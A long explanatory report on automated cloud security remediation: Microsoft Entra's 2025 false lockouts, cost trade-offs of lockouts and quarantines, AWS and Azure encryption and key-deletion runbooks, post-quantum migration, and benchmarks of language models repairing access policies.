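The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros, a publication for administrators, noticed the problem on Saturday morning when Teams, Microsoft's chat program, could not log in. The organization's audit log showed that an internal Microsoft process created an identity for an application called MACE Credential Revocation at 05:00:42 UTC on April 19. At 05:01, the application moved forward the date on the writer's account, which invalidated the refresh tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros explains that MACE stands for Microsoft Account Compromise Exchange, a part of Entra that distributes notices of leaked credentials.

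Other administrators saw an unfamiliar application appear minutes before the alerts, and many concluded that Microsoft had released a faulty leak detector. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) described the incident that way. According to the report that Wancore republished, Microsoft told one affected organization that the application's rollout had caused the problem. TechRadar reports that someone else heard the cause was a regional outage, although there was no record of one.

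The audit log is consistent with Microsoft's later account. MACE invalidated the tokens because Microsoft was cleaning up after its own logging error. The two explanations differ on whether the software had compared users' passwords with stolen ones and found false matches.

The evidence suggests that false matches did not cause the lockouts. Microsoft's *ID Protection FAQ* describes how the normal detector receives stolen usernames with their passwords and checks them against the customer's accounts. Affected users had unique passwords, and Petri notes that some of them logged in without a password. A password comparison is unlikely to wrongly match so many such accounts in one night. A bulk job that marked every account it processed would produce this pattern.

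Microsoft's notice doesn't explain why invalidating a token raised an alert about a leaked credential. Perhaps MACE, which normally passes on such alerts, treated every account in the job as a confirmed leak. BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* (2025) reports that Microsoft promised affected customers a review after its investigation.

#### Why the dates differ

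According to Microsoft's notice, the alerts occurred between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday, April 20. The audit log records the revocation at 05:01 UTC on Saturday, April 19. A listing of BleepingComputer's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025) is timestamped 22:04 on April 19, with no time zone. Even if that time is US Eastern, the report appeared about two hours before the period in Microsoft's notice began.

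Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) dates the start to the evening of April 18. This matches the audit log, since 05:01 UTC on Saturday was 22:01 on Friday at Microsoft's headquarters on the US Pacific coast. Microsoft almost certainly gave the right hours but dated its window a day late, since moving the window back 24 hours places the revocation inside it.

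The mistake could have misled administrators. Field Effect, a security company, told its customers to ignore alerts from Microsoft's stated window and investigate any others. Anyone who followed this advice would have investigated Saturday's false alerts and ignored any genuine ones from early Sunday.

#### Getting people back in

Administrators could restore access by marking a user as safe in Entra, or the user could reset their password. Petri advised checking when Entra had last updated each user's risk and clearing only the accounts this incident had affected. Clearing every flagged user would have been quicker but would also have cleared any accounts whose credentials had really been stolen.

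Field Effect complained that security teams spent hours of Easter weekend investigating what looked like a live attack. Office 365 for IT Pros described the timing as fortunate because administrators had time to repair accounts. The same error on a Tuesday morning would have stopped far more people from working.

An approval gate would probably have helped as little here as in the Azure outage, because nobody expected the alerts and so the reviewer is unlikely to have been told about them. A trial on a few dozen accounts would have been more likely to reveal the problem. Microsoft could probably have accepted the short delay, because the tokens were in its own logs rather than on a public website.

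### A false lockout and a missed theft

The damage from a missed theft varies widely. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined 119 exposed GitHub tokens that together opened 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. Some opened no repositories, and one opened 3,496. Another gave administrator access to a company's payment services and to the files that define its whole infrastructure.

AWS keys show a similar spread. Among the accounts whose costs Truffle Security could read, the median account spent three cents in July 2026, while nine spent more than $10,000. Spending is only a rough guide to what a thief could steal or add to the bill, but these figures suggest that most of the keys belong to abandoned experiments and a few to working businesses. Owners have probably disabled many of the keys that thieves used heavily, so the keys that still work may look less harmful than leaked keys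 in general.

How much disruption a lockout causes depends mainly on whether a person or a program uses the credential. An employee with a working reset page may lose ten minutes. A program can't reset its own key, so an online shop that runs on the locked key may stay down until an engineer installs a new key.

A simple comparison uses three quantities. Let *p* be the chance that a thief abuses the credential before its owner replaces it, *T* the loss if that happens, and *F* the cost of the lockout. The owner bears *F* whether or not a thief ever appears, since the program stops either way. If the lockout completely prevents the abuse, it is worthwhile when

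*p* × *T* > *F*.

If locking out an employee costs $100 and a thief could get $20,000 through the account, the software should lock it at any *p* above 0.5%. Even a poor detector could justify a lockout at that threshold. For a published key, *p* can also rise within a minute or two, which leaves little time for the kind of review in the earlier test.

The calculation treats each account separately, though, and one error can raise thousands of false alerts together. Locking out 20,000 employees would cost $2 million at $100 each, and probably more, because they would all need the same help desk at once. A sudden jump in alerts is also a reason to lower the estimate of *p*. If a third of a company's accounts are flagged as high-risk within an hour, with no suspicious logins, a fault in the detector is a likely explanation, although a real breach of the login system could look much the same.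 Instead of locking everyone out, the software could require them to log in again with a second check, which would stop most thieves and let most employees return to work within minutes.

### Partial, expiring and easily appealed restrictions

A partial restriction reduces *F* but also lets some thefts through. Suppose an online shop depends on a key that has leaked. Disabling the key would cost $40,000 in lost sales, while a thief could do $200,000 of damage. A quarantine that interrupts only minor features would cost $5,000 and prevent three quarters of the damage. The expected losses in this invented case are as follows.

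| Chance of abuse (*p*) | Leave the key working | Quarantine it | Disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $5,500 | $40,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| 80% | $160,000 | $45,000 | $40,000 |

Quarantine is the cheapest response for any *p* between about 3% and 70%, so software that can quarantine a key needs a much less precise estimate of *p* than software that can only disable the key or leave it alone. This advantage disappears if the quarantine blocks the shop's main function, as the AWS policy would if the shop used that key to read its product pictures from S3.

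Another weakness of partial restrictions is that owners can ignore them. Of the 7,590 working keys that Truffle Security found to belong to ordinary AWS users, 929 were under a quarantine policy. For 112 of these, it was the original version, which AWS stopped applying in 2023, so those keys still worked after at least three years under restriction. These numbers don't give the share of owners who ignore a quarantine, because owners who responded by deleting their keys aren't in the sample.

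A deadline for replacing the leaked key would help. The provider could quarantine the key at once and disable it two weeks later unless the owner replaced it or asked for more time. If nobody had used the key for more than a year, the provider could disable it immediately, since *F* would probably be close to zero.

A restriction that ends on its own limits the harm of a false alarm, because access returns even if nobody notices the mistake. It works best when the danger also ends on its own. For a stolen service account token, Google Cloud advises customers to disable the account, wait at least 60 minutes for the token to expire, and then re-enable it. Customers who have extended token lifetimes have to wait longer. Those who can't tolerate the interruption can temporarily deny the account access to sensitive functions instead.

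The same approach would fail for a key that never expires. CyberDesserts recorded someone using a decoy key at least 17 hours after the researchers had taken the server offline. A lockout that ended after an hour would have let that person back in. Customers can prepare for this by giving keys an end date, and Google Cloud lets them set a lifetime of one hour to 90 days for new keys. Programs then need new keys regularly, and a failure to supply them would cause an outage.

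An easy appeal shortens a false lockout, even without a time limit. In Entra, a blocked user can lift the block by proving their identity in another way and setting a new password. The writer at Office 365 for IT Pros regained access this way without waiting for Microsoft to admit the error. A thief who has only the old password can't do the same, but this safeguard fails if the thief also controls the user's phone. An unattended program can't appeal this way, so a partial restriction suits programs better.

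People also need to know whether an alert is real before they can safely dismiss it. On the Saturday of the lockouts, the service health dashboard for the writer's organization showed no problem with Entra. The writer suspected a false alarm but reset the password anyway, which was sensible because it took only a few minutes. An administrator with hundreds of locked accounts had a harder choice, because marking them all as safe would get people working fastest but could let an attacker back in.

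## Automatic enforcement of encryption

Turning on encryption seems safer to automate than cutting off access, because nobody loses a permission. AWS made encryption the default for new S3 objects in January 2023. Its announcement, *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default*, promised that performance would not suffer and that customers needed to do nothing. The change was safe because S3 manages the encryption keys itself and decrypts an object for anyone allowed to fetch it, so readers needed no separate permission to decrypt.

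Many of the encryption changes that customers still automate carry more risk. They may encrypt data with a key that readers need separate permission to use, or require a new disk or database.

### What the AWS runbooks change

One AWS runbook sets a bucket's default encryption, which S3 applies to any new file uploaded without its own encryption settings. Files already in the bucket do not change, because S3 encrypts each file separately. To change an old file's encryption, someone has to copy the file over itself.

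The runbook for EBS, the AWS service that provides virtual disks, has the same limit. It turns on default encryption for one account in one region, then checks that the setting is on. AWS notes that disks created before the run stay unencrypted, so a successful run does not fix the unencrypted disks an audit has already found.

Even a setting that affects only new data can cause a failure. AWS offers a runbook that encrypts a topic in SNS, its notification service, under a customer managed key. Any service that sends messages to the topic then needs permission to use that key. If a monitoring alarm lacks the permission, the alarm still goes off but nobody receives the message. AWS calls this runbook a baseline and recommends different keys for different topics, which gives administrators more key policies to set correctly.

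Another runbook can weaken protection while leaving encryption on. It enables bucket keys, which save money by reducing the number of requests S3 makes to KMS. According to AWS, if the administrator doesn't name a KMS key, the bucket's default becomes encryption with keys that S3 manages. If the bucket previously used a customer managed key, reading new files would apparently no longer require separate permission to use that key.

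### Replacing a disk or a database

AWS cannot encrypt an existing EBS disk in place. To encrypt one, an engineer stops the machine and takes a snapshot, which is a copy of the disk at one moment. The engineer then creates an encrypted disk from the snapshot, swaps it for the old one and restarts the machine. If the machine keeps running during the copy, anything it writes after the snapshot will be missing from the new disk.

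Databases in RDS, AWS's managed database service, need a similar procedure. The engineer makes an encrypted copy of a snapshot and restores a new database from it. The new database has its own network address, so the engineer must redirect every program that uses the database or rename both databases so that the new one takes over the old address.

For Redshift, the AWS data warehouse service, a runbook starts the replacement with one command. Redshift moves the data to new encrypted storage, and users may be unable to write to the warehouse during part of the move. AWS warns that the runbook can't change the key on a warehouse that is already encrypted. The administrator must first turn encryption off. Software that enforces the use of a particular key would therefore have to leave the data unencrypted for a while.

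Software can carry out all these steps, but a person has to decide when the business can tolerate an interruption and when to delete the old disk. While the old disk exists, its unencrypted data remain exposed, so a company with a legal duty to encrypt them hasn't yet met it. But once the disk is deleted, the engineer can't go back to it if the new one turns out to be incomplete. A reasonable compromise is to let software prepare and test the encrypted copy, and have the owner choose the time of the swap and approve the deletion.

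### A partner who can no longer read the files

In an invented example, a retailer saves a stock list to an S3 bucket every night at 02:00, and a delivery company with its own AWS account reads it at 06:00. The bucket's policy lets the delivery company fetch files. That permission is enough to read the list because S3 manages the encryption keys.

On Tuesday afternoon, a rule flags the bucket for not using a customer managed key, and a runbook changes the bucket's default encryption key to one of the retailer's keys. Nothing fails that day, because the existing files keep their old encryption. At 02:00 on Wednesday, S3 encrypts the new list under the retailer's key. When the delivery company requests the list at 06:00, the bucket policy allows the request and S3 calls KMS to decrypt the file's data key. The call fails because the key's policy doesn't give the delivery company permission to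 decrypt. The program gets an "access denied" error, and the drivers have no list for the day.

An engineer could easily look for the cause in the wrong place. The bucket policy hasn't changed, and a test with Tuesday's file succeeds. According to its record, the runbook completed without an error about 16 hours earlier.

Changing the default back would fix Thursday's list, but Wednesday's would stay under the retailer's key until someone rewrote it. Giving the delivery company permission to decrypt is quicker and makes both lists readable. The retailer must edit the key's policy, and the delivery company's administrator must allow its own program to use the key. The retailer's software can't make the second change, which is in the delivery company's account. With an AWS managed key, this repair would have been impossible, and the retailer would have had to rewrite Wednesday's list.

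Software could have predicted the failure by comparing two lists. Let *B* be the outside identities that the bucket policy allows to read files, and *K* the outside identities that the key's policy allows to decrypt. The identities that will lose access to new files are

*B* \ *K*,

meaning everyone in *B* who is not in *K*. If anyone is on that list, the software should stop and send it to a person. An empty list isn't proof of safety, because the partner's own account may still lack the necessary permission. The retailer can test this by asking the partner to open one sample file under the new key before changing the default.

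### Disabling and deleting keys

Disabling a key affects far more data than changing a default, because nobody can use the key to decrypt anything, including old files and backups, until an administrator enables it again. The data don't change, so enabling the key makes them readable again, but it doesn't repair whatever failed in the meantime.

Disabling a KMS key can cause some failures weeks later. A running machine keeps the data key for its encrypted disk in memory, so it can carry on without the KMS key, but it will fail to start again once it has stopped.

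Deleting an AWS KMS key is permanent. AWS can't recover the key, and backups encrypted with it become unreadable too. AWS therefore requires the customer to schedule the deletion with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days (30 by default). Nobody can use the key during this period, so a program that still needs it fails while an administrator can still cancel the deletion. After canceling, the administrator has to enable the key again.

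This gives people a chance to review the deletion, but AWS deletes the key if nobody reacts during the waiting period, whereas an unanswered approval request would stop the change. The wait is therefore useful only if something fails before it ends and someone connects the failure to the key. AWS customers can make that connection much easier by setting an alarm for attempts to use a key awaiting deletion.

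If a job runs at regular intervals, the chance that it runs at least once during the wait is the length of the wait divided by the interval, up to 100%. The table assumes someone schedules the deletion at a random point in the job's cycle.

| How often a job uses the key | 7-day wait | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 23% | 99% | 100% |
| Quarterly | 8% | 33% | 99% |
| Yearly | 2% | 8% | 25% |

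The yearly invoice job from the earlier example would most likely not run during even a 90-day wait. An administrator can test for longer by disabling the key for a full year before scheduling its deletion. Keeping a disabled key costs about a dollar a month and adds little danger. In the test of when review is worthwhile, the expected loss from waiting (*A*) is close to zero, while *H* could be the loss of every file encrypted under the key. Software can reasonably propose keys for deletion, but a person should approve each one.

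Customers can avoid the AWS waiting period by importing the secret part of a key from outside. They can then delete that part from AWS immediately, and only someone who has kept a copy can restore it.

### A protective setting that nobody can switch off

Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing keys, passwords and certificates, also delays permanent deletion. Its *soft delete* feature keeps deleted items recoverable for 7 to 90 days (90 by default). The customer chooses the period when creating the vault and can't change it later. Soft delete is on by default, and customers can't disable it.

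Someone with the right permission can still end the wait early by *purging* the deleted item, which destroys it permanently. Microsoft says its approach "effectively requires quorum", meaning the agreement of more than one person, but this depends on the company using the service giving the permissions to delete and to purge to different people.

*Purge protection* prevents a deleted key from being permanently removed before its retention period ends. It is off by default, but Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault soft delete overview* recommends it for encryption keys. Once a customer enables it, nobody, including Microsoft, can disable or override it, according to Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault recovery management with soft delete and purge protection*. This protects against an attacker or employee who gains full administrator rights, because even an administrator can't shorten the retention period.

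Security checklists push customers to turn on purge protection. Tenable's *8.3.5 Ensure 'Purge protection' is set to 'Enabled'* describes such a check and warns that the setting is permanent. Software that enforced the checklist on every vault would therefore make a change that can't be rolled back.

The harm from a mistake would usually be small, though. A team's nightly test might create, delete and purge a vault, then reuse its name the next night. With purge protection on, the team can't reuse the name until the waiting period ends, which could take 90 days. It would have to recover the old vault each time or choose new names. Losing a production key would be much worse, so automatic enforcement makes sense for vaults that hold encryption keys, with an exception for short-lived test vaults. The software can't lengthen a waiting period already fixed at seven days, so someone would have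 to create a new vault and plan the move.

Recovery from deletion is also incomplete. Tenable notes that a deleted vault loses its role assignments, the records of who may use it. After recovery, programs that relied on those assignments can't reach their keys until an administrator recreates the assignments. The administrator needs a list of the old ones, which should come from an audit trail or a definition file kept outside the vault.

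### Attackers who encrypted other people's files

In early 2025, AWS reported attacks in which criminals locked customers out of their data using an S3 feature called server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C). The customer sends a key with each request, and S3 uses it to encrypt or decrypt the file. AWS's *Using server-side encryption with customer-provided keys (SSE-C)* states that the customer is responsible for managing the keys. SentinelOne's *Cloud Ransomware Developments* explains that AWS stores only a cryptographic hash of each key, which can confirm a key but can't be used to recreate it.

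The attackers used valid credentials obtained from customers to copy large numbers of files over the originals, sending their own encryption key with each request. S3 replaced each readable file with one that only the attackers could decrypt. The method exploited no flaw in S3, and every file remained encrypted throughout, so a check for encryption at rest would have passed.

*Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* describes automatic measures that AWS says stopped "a high percentage of attempts", but it doesn't give the percentage or explain how the measures work. AWS also acknowledges that it can't reliably tell malicious use from valid use. A company replacing its own SSE-C keys would produce much the same pattern as an attack, because it has to copy each file over itself with a new key. If AWS had blocked every large batch of such copies, it would have interrupted legitimate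 work.

An audit trail could show which identity had overwritten the files, but it couldn't restore them. AWS recommends S3 Versioning, which keeps earlier versions of each file, and separate backups of critical data. Versioning only helps if it was on before the attack and the stolen credentials don't include permission to delete the old versions. AWS also advised customers who don't use SSE-C to block it with a Deny statement, either on a single bucket or across the organization.

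#### How AWS changed the default

AWS later made blocking SSE-C the default. In November 2025, it introduced a simpler way to turn off SSE-C for a bucket (AWS, *Amazon S3 adds new bucket-level setting to standardize encryption types*, 2025). It also announced that the default would start changing on April 6, 2026, which gave customers 138 days to prepare. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) describes how the change applied.

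| Bucket | Change in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Any new general purpose bucket | SSE-C off by default |
| Existing bucket in an account with no SSE-C files | SSE-C off for new writes |
| Existing bucket in an account that uses SSE-C | No change |

This was a well-designed automatic change. AWS exempted existing buckets based on what customers had stored, so owners didn't need to register an exemption in advance. Customers can reverse the setting with one command. Because the change affects only new writes, it doesn't stop anyone from reading files they encrypted earlier.

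The new default could still break some programs. A program that creates a bucket each month and writes SSE-C files to it would fail at the next new bucket, even if AWS left all the account's existing buckets unchanged. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* tells customers that such applications must now enable SSE-C deliberately. AWS also warns that automatic copying of SSE-C files fails if the receiving bucket blocks them.

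Existing buckets in the accounts that AWS exempted remain open to the original attack unless their owners block SSE-C. In other accounts, the new default stops only attackers whose stolen credentials lack s3:PutEncryptionConfiguration, the permission needed to turn SSE-C back on. An organization-wide Deny statement is stronger because an attacker inside an ordinary member account can't remove it.

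### Pressure to replace cryptography quickly

Deciding how much encryption work to automate became more urgent in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two AI companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US *post-quantum* standards, which are meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

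Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to those standards. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", while eight large technology companies backed a faster move. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised "a measured approach" for most users (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

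Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, who thinks widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026) also gives an advance against common elliptic curves as the probable explanation. Computers use these curves to agree on a secret over an open connection and to verify digital signatures. S3 encrypts stored files with AES-256, which doesn't use elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right, running the storage runbooks more often would do little to fix the problem.

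Jeff Wang is an executive at Cognition, which sells an AI software engineer called Devin. In *Post-quantum encryption upgrades could fall to cloud AI agents* (Anthony, 2026), he says the migration is "not that much different" from fixing vulnerabilities across many systems, which agents already do. The comparison is fair for finding and editing old code, but it fits less well where another organization also has to change its systems or where the steps must happen in a particular order.

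R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) explains that operators can't take all the steps on the NSA's list at once. They can make some configuration changes immediately, but they can't issue new certificates until they have set up the authorities that sign them. The institute warns that trying to finish immediately, rather than begin immediately, would cause outages. Automation also can't remove every delay. The institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the relevant federal certification as of September 2026.

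#### Which steps can run unattended

The NSA's first step is to inventory where an organization uses cryptography. Software can do most of this unattended because it only needs to read settings and code. It should have read-only access, and people should check its results against systems it can't scan, such as old equipment that isn't connected to the cloud.

Adding a post-quantum option to encrypted web connections is also a good candidate for automation. These connections use TLS, a protocol in which the two computers choose a method both support. Latacora recommends X25519MLKEM768, which combines a common elliptic curve with ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard. An eavesdropper would have to break both parts. If a visitor's browser doesn't support the combination, the server can still use an older method, so adding it rarely cuts anyone off.

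Much of this change has already happened without each website owner approving it. Latacora cites figures showing that about six in ten responding sites among the 10,000 most popular used the combined method, and that 73% of human traffic to the network company Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption. Delay matters because an upgrade can't protect a connection that someone has already recorded and could decrypt years later. Connections that carry long-lived secrets should therefore be upgraded first, including the link between a content delivery network and the company's own servers, which an upgrade at the network's edge may not cover.

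Removing the older methods needs more care, because any program that supports only those will lose its connection. Software can first log which clients still use them, as in a report-only trial. If the log shows none over a full business cycle, the removal could run unattended in small stages. If a client still uses them, such as a hospital's scanner or a partner's payment system, a person has to arrange an upgrade or accept the interruption.

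The replacement algorithms are also in some doubt. In late November 2026, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum standard for signatures. Latacora says that the research speeds up solving only problems much larger than those the standards use, and gives no reason to delay the migration. Even so, companies may have to switch algorithms again. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from the British cybersecurity agency NCSC, treats the ability to change algorithms as part of the migration. Software that can swap an algorithm in one place and test the result is more useful for this than a one-time edit of thousands of files.

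Signatures on software updates are the hardest part to automate safely. A device checks each update against a key it already trusts, so engineers must get it to trust the new key before they retire the old one. If they reverse the order, the device will reject every later update, including any update meant to fix the mistake, and someone may have to visit each device. Software can sign the updates and test them on a few devices, but a person should confirm that every device has accepted the new key before anything removes the old one.

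## Language models that rewrite access policies

The AWS runbook that detaches an over-broad policy removes every permission in it, including those that people use every day. A language model can instead rewrite the policy to remove only the dangerous part. But the new version can look right and still give access to the wrong folder. To catch such errors, Hall and colleagues built CloudFix, which tests each version the model writes against a list of requests.

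### How CloudFix repairs a policy

An administrator gives CloudFix a policy that may be faulty, a list of requests the policy must allow, and a list of requests it must deny. CloudFix translates the policy and the requests into logical formulas and runs an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once. If the policy handles every request correctly, CloudFix returns it unchanged.

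Otherwise, CloudFix looks for the faulty statements. If the policy allows a request it should deny, CloudFix tests each Allow statement on its own and flags those that allow the request. If the policy denies a request it should allow, CloudFix combines each Deny statement with a made-up policy that allows everything, and flags the statement if the combination still denies the request. If CloudFix flags no Deny statement, the policy lacks an Allow statement that covers the request.

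The language model receives the policy, both lists and a report linking each failure to the responsible statements. It writes a new version, which CloudFix tests in the same way. The loop ends when a version handles every request correctly or after a set number of rounds (five in the experiments). If no version passes, CloudFix returns the best one, so somebody still has to check whether it fully repairs the policy.

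### A small policy repaired by hand

Suppose a finance role has a policy for a storage bucket called *invoices*, which contains the folders *open*, *disputed* and *archive*. Statement 1 allows every S3 action on every file in the bucket. Statement 2 denies every S3 action on files in *disputed*. The owner lists four requests.

| Request | Required result | Result under the original policy | Cause of the error |
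|---|---|---|---|
| Read *open/march.pdf* | Allow | Allow | None |
| Delete *open/march.pdf* | Deny | Allow | Statement 1 |
| Read *disputed/summary.pdf* | Allow | Deny | Statement 2 |
| Write a file to the *reports* bucket | Allow | Deny | No matching Allow statement |

In round one, the model narrows statement 1 to reading files and adds a statement that lets the role write to *reports*. This corrects the results of the delete and write requests, but statement 2 still blocks the summary. In round two, the model deletes statement 2. All four requests now get the required result, and CloudFix accepts the policy.

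The role can now read every disputed invoice, which statement 2 was meant to prevent. The test didn't catch this because the list included only one file in that folder. Suppose the owner adds a fifth request, to read *disputed/letter.pdf*, which the policy must deny. The round-two version fails this test. In round three, the model deletes statement 2 again but also narrows statement 1 to reading the *open* folder and the one summary file. All five requests now get the required result, and the role can't read the disputed letters because no statement allows it.

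The repaired policy also stops the role from reading the archive, which statement 1 of the original policy allowed. A program reads the archive every January to prepare the annual accounts, but nobody put that request on the list. The repaired policy therefore passes every test, even though the program can no longer prepare the accounts.

### What the CloudFix experiments found

Hall and colleagues searched 9,968 posts on AWS re:Post, a public forum where customers ask for help, and collected 282 faulty policies. Most were short (the average was 1.58 statements), and only about one statement in ten denied access.

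Companies keep their request logs private, so the researchers generated requests from the text of each policy. About 60% were requests that should be allowed and 40% were requests that should be denied. To create errors for the model to fix, they reversed the required result for some requests and altered details such as the identity or resource. The test therefore measures whether a model can make a policy fit a list of requests and required results, not whether the repaired policy would have satisfied the person who posted it.

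The main results come from CodeLlama, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The table shows how many policies it fully repaired within five rounds.

| Requests per policy | With the fault report | Without the fault report |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.0% | 48.2% |
| 20 | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| 30 | 54.3% | 22.3% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 0% |

Telling the model which statement caused each failure helped a lot at 10 and 30 requests, and less at 20. At 10 requests, it also cut the average repair time from 370 seconds to 137, mainly because the model needed fewer rounds. At 50 requests, repairs nearly always failed with or without this information, and the small difference in average accuracy could be due to chance. The seven policies that CloudFix repaired at that size each had a single statement.

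CloudFix succeeded most often with 10 requests and less often with longer lists. This decline matters because a longer list describes the owner's needs better. A wrong repair can pass most easily when the list has only 10 requests.

Some of CodeLlama's nearly correct repairs left out Deny statements. Worse repairs dropped conditions, such as a restriction to certain network addresses, or replaced the correct identity with a made-up one. In the worst group, 46% of policies never improved because the model kept producing text that wasn't a valid policy. CloudFix could detect the dropped denials and restrictions only because the lists included requests that exposed them. If every request on a list came from the office network, a policy without its address restriction would pass, and a thief could use stolen credentials from anywhere.

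The researchers also tested the repaired policies on requests the model had not seen. The policies handled 84.9% of these correctly, compared with 79.9% without the fault report. However, the unseen requests were close variants of listed ones, such as reading *data12* instead of *data3*. A separate need, like the January accounts, is much harder to infer.

In a trial on 10 policies, GPT-5 wrote the request lists from forum users' descriptions of what they wanted. CloudFix then raised the share of correctly handled requests from 46.7% to 86.4%. GPT-5 also had the corrected policy for each case, so the trial doesn't show that a model can produce a good list from the description alone.

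Three other small open models fully repaired only 7% to 14% of the policies at 30 requests. Hall and colleagues used small models because of hardware limits and because a company can run them without sending its policies to an outside provider. These scores are a poor guide to what larger models can do.

### Larger models in 2026

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested two much larger models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models wrote policies from descriptions rather than repairing existing ones, so the results aren't directly comparable with CloudFix's. The models used Cedar, an AWS policy language in which a denial also overrides any permission.

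GPT-6 Astra wrote a valid policy in 98% of 375 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5 did so in all of them. But only 34% of GPT-6 Astra's policies and 31% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check of what the policy allowed. Each model had one attempt per scenario and no feedback.

One requirement in the dataset shows how a valid policy can grant too much access. A finance manager may pay invoices only during business hours, and the invoice must be approved unless the manager is on the corporate network. Writing the network exception as a separate Allow rule is a natural mistake. One matching Allow rule is enough to grant a request, so managers on the corporate network could then pay invoices at midnight. The exception was meant to lift only the approval requirement. Someone who reads each rule separately could easily miss the error.

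Specific feedback helped here too. After training on correct Cedar policies, a 9-billion-parameter model passed every check in 42.9% of scenarios. The figure rose to 64.0% when the researchers asked for a repair and told the model which checks had failed, usually with an example of a wrongly handled request. Telling it only that it had failed added 2 percentage points.

Further training on 1,024 cases from a single invented organization with fixed roles and actions helped even more, and the model then solved 243 of 256 new cases. A company that keeps its vocabulary stable may therefore get better results than those in the general tests. Some of the recorded errors may also be differences of interpretation, since software generated the checks from descriptions that were sometimes ambiguous.

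### What a formal check proves

Let *L*(*P*) be the set of all requests that policy *P* allows. If *A* is the list of requests to allow and *D* the list of requests to deny, CloudFix checks that

*A* ⊆ *L*(*P*) and *D* ∩ *L*(*P*) = ∅.

To pass, the policy must allow every request in *A* and none in *D*. If the lists contain 50 requests, a pass proves that the policy handles those 50 as specified, but proves nothing about other requests. There can be far more of these, because a bucket may hold millions of files, and each can be combined with many actions, identities and network addresses.

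A solver can also reason about all possible requests at once. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use this to check a policy against two boundaries. The *floor*, *F*, is the set of requests that the policy must allow, and the *ceiling*, *C*, is the set of requests that it may allow. The solver checks that

*F* ⊆ *L*(*P*) ⊆ *C*.

For the finance role, the owner could set both boundaries to reading *open*, *archive* and the disputed summary, plus writing to *reports*. This would reject both bad repairs above, because the round-two version allows more than the ceiling and the round-three version allows less than the floor. When such a check fails, the solver can usually return a *counterexample*, a specific request that the policy handles wrongly. AutoCedar passes this counterexample to the model with an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy.

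Somebody still has to define the minimum and maximum permissions that the solver checks a policy against. If the owner forgets that the January accounts require reading the archive, the minimum will omit that permission and the maximum will exclude it. The solver would then reject the correct policy and certify the one that breaks the accounts.

This kind of error appeared in AutoCedar's own tests. AutoCedar splits a written description into small conditions for a reviewer to approve, then calculates the boundaries from them. On 200 cases with a known correct policy, it produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar finished 197 cases, and all 197 policies passed their checks, but 19 of them were still wrong, all because the boundaries were wrong.

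In 16 of those 19, the floor required access that the correct policy denies. These errors are hard to notice in use because employees get an error message and complain when they lose access, but don't complain when they have too much. The researchers have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers, and the descriptions they used were more explicit than most companies' documents.

A mistake can also go undetected because the policy's vocabulary is too limited. In one of the researchers' examples, a musician wants to let her band's members download her album. If the policy can record that someone is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, members of any band can download it. The boundaries use the same vocabulary, so no later check detects this. A person has to notice the problem when the vocabulary is set.

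Even a correct proof about one policy may not show whether a request will succeed, because AWS considers several policies together. In the invented case of the retailer and the delivery company, a solver could have correctly proved that the bucket policy let the delivery company fetch the stock list. The drivers still wouldn't have had the list, because the key's policy didn't let the delivery company decrypt it.

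### Repairs that introduce new faults

Many companies check repairs with a security scanner, which looks for known weaknesses but doesn't determine who can access which resources. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tested how well language models repair the files that define cloud systems. The benchmark has 70 faulty files, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, and each breaks a different rule of the scanner Checkov. Each of three models tried to repair every file with each of three methods, for 630 runs.

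Chauhan counted a repair as verified if the file was valid, the original finding was gone and the scanner reported no new ones. The table shows the share of Terraform repairs that were verified and, in parentheses, the share that introduced new findings.

| Model | One attempt, general instruction | One attempt, told which rule failed | Up to three attempts with scanner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
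| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% (0%) | 34% (4%) | 92% (2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% (0%) | 32% (10%) | 68% (8%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% (12%) | 42% (0%) | 70% (6%) |

All of these files were valid, so a syntax check alone would have accepted them. New faults were more common in one part of the Kubernetes test, where 45% of Llama 4 Maverick's single-attempt repairs introduced at least one. With scanner feedback, none of its final Kubernetes repairs introduced a new fault.

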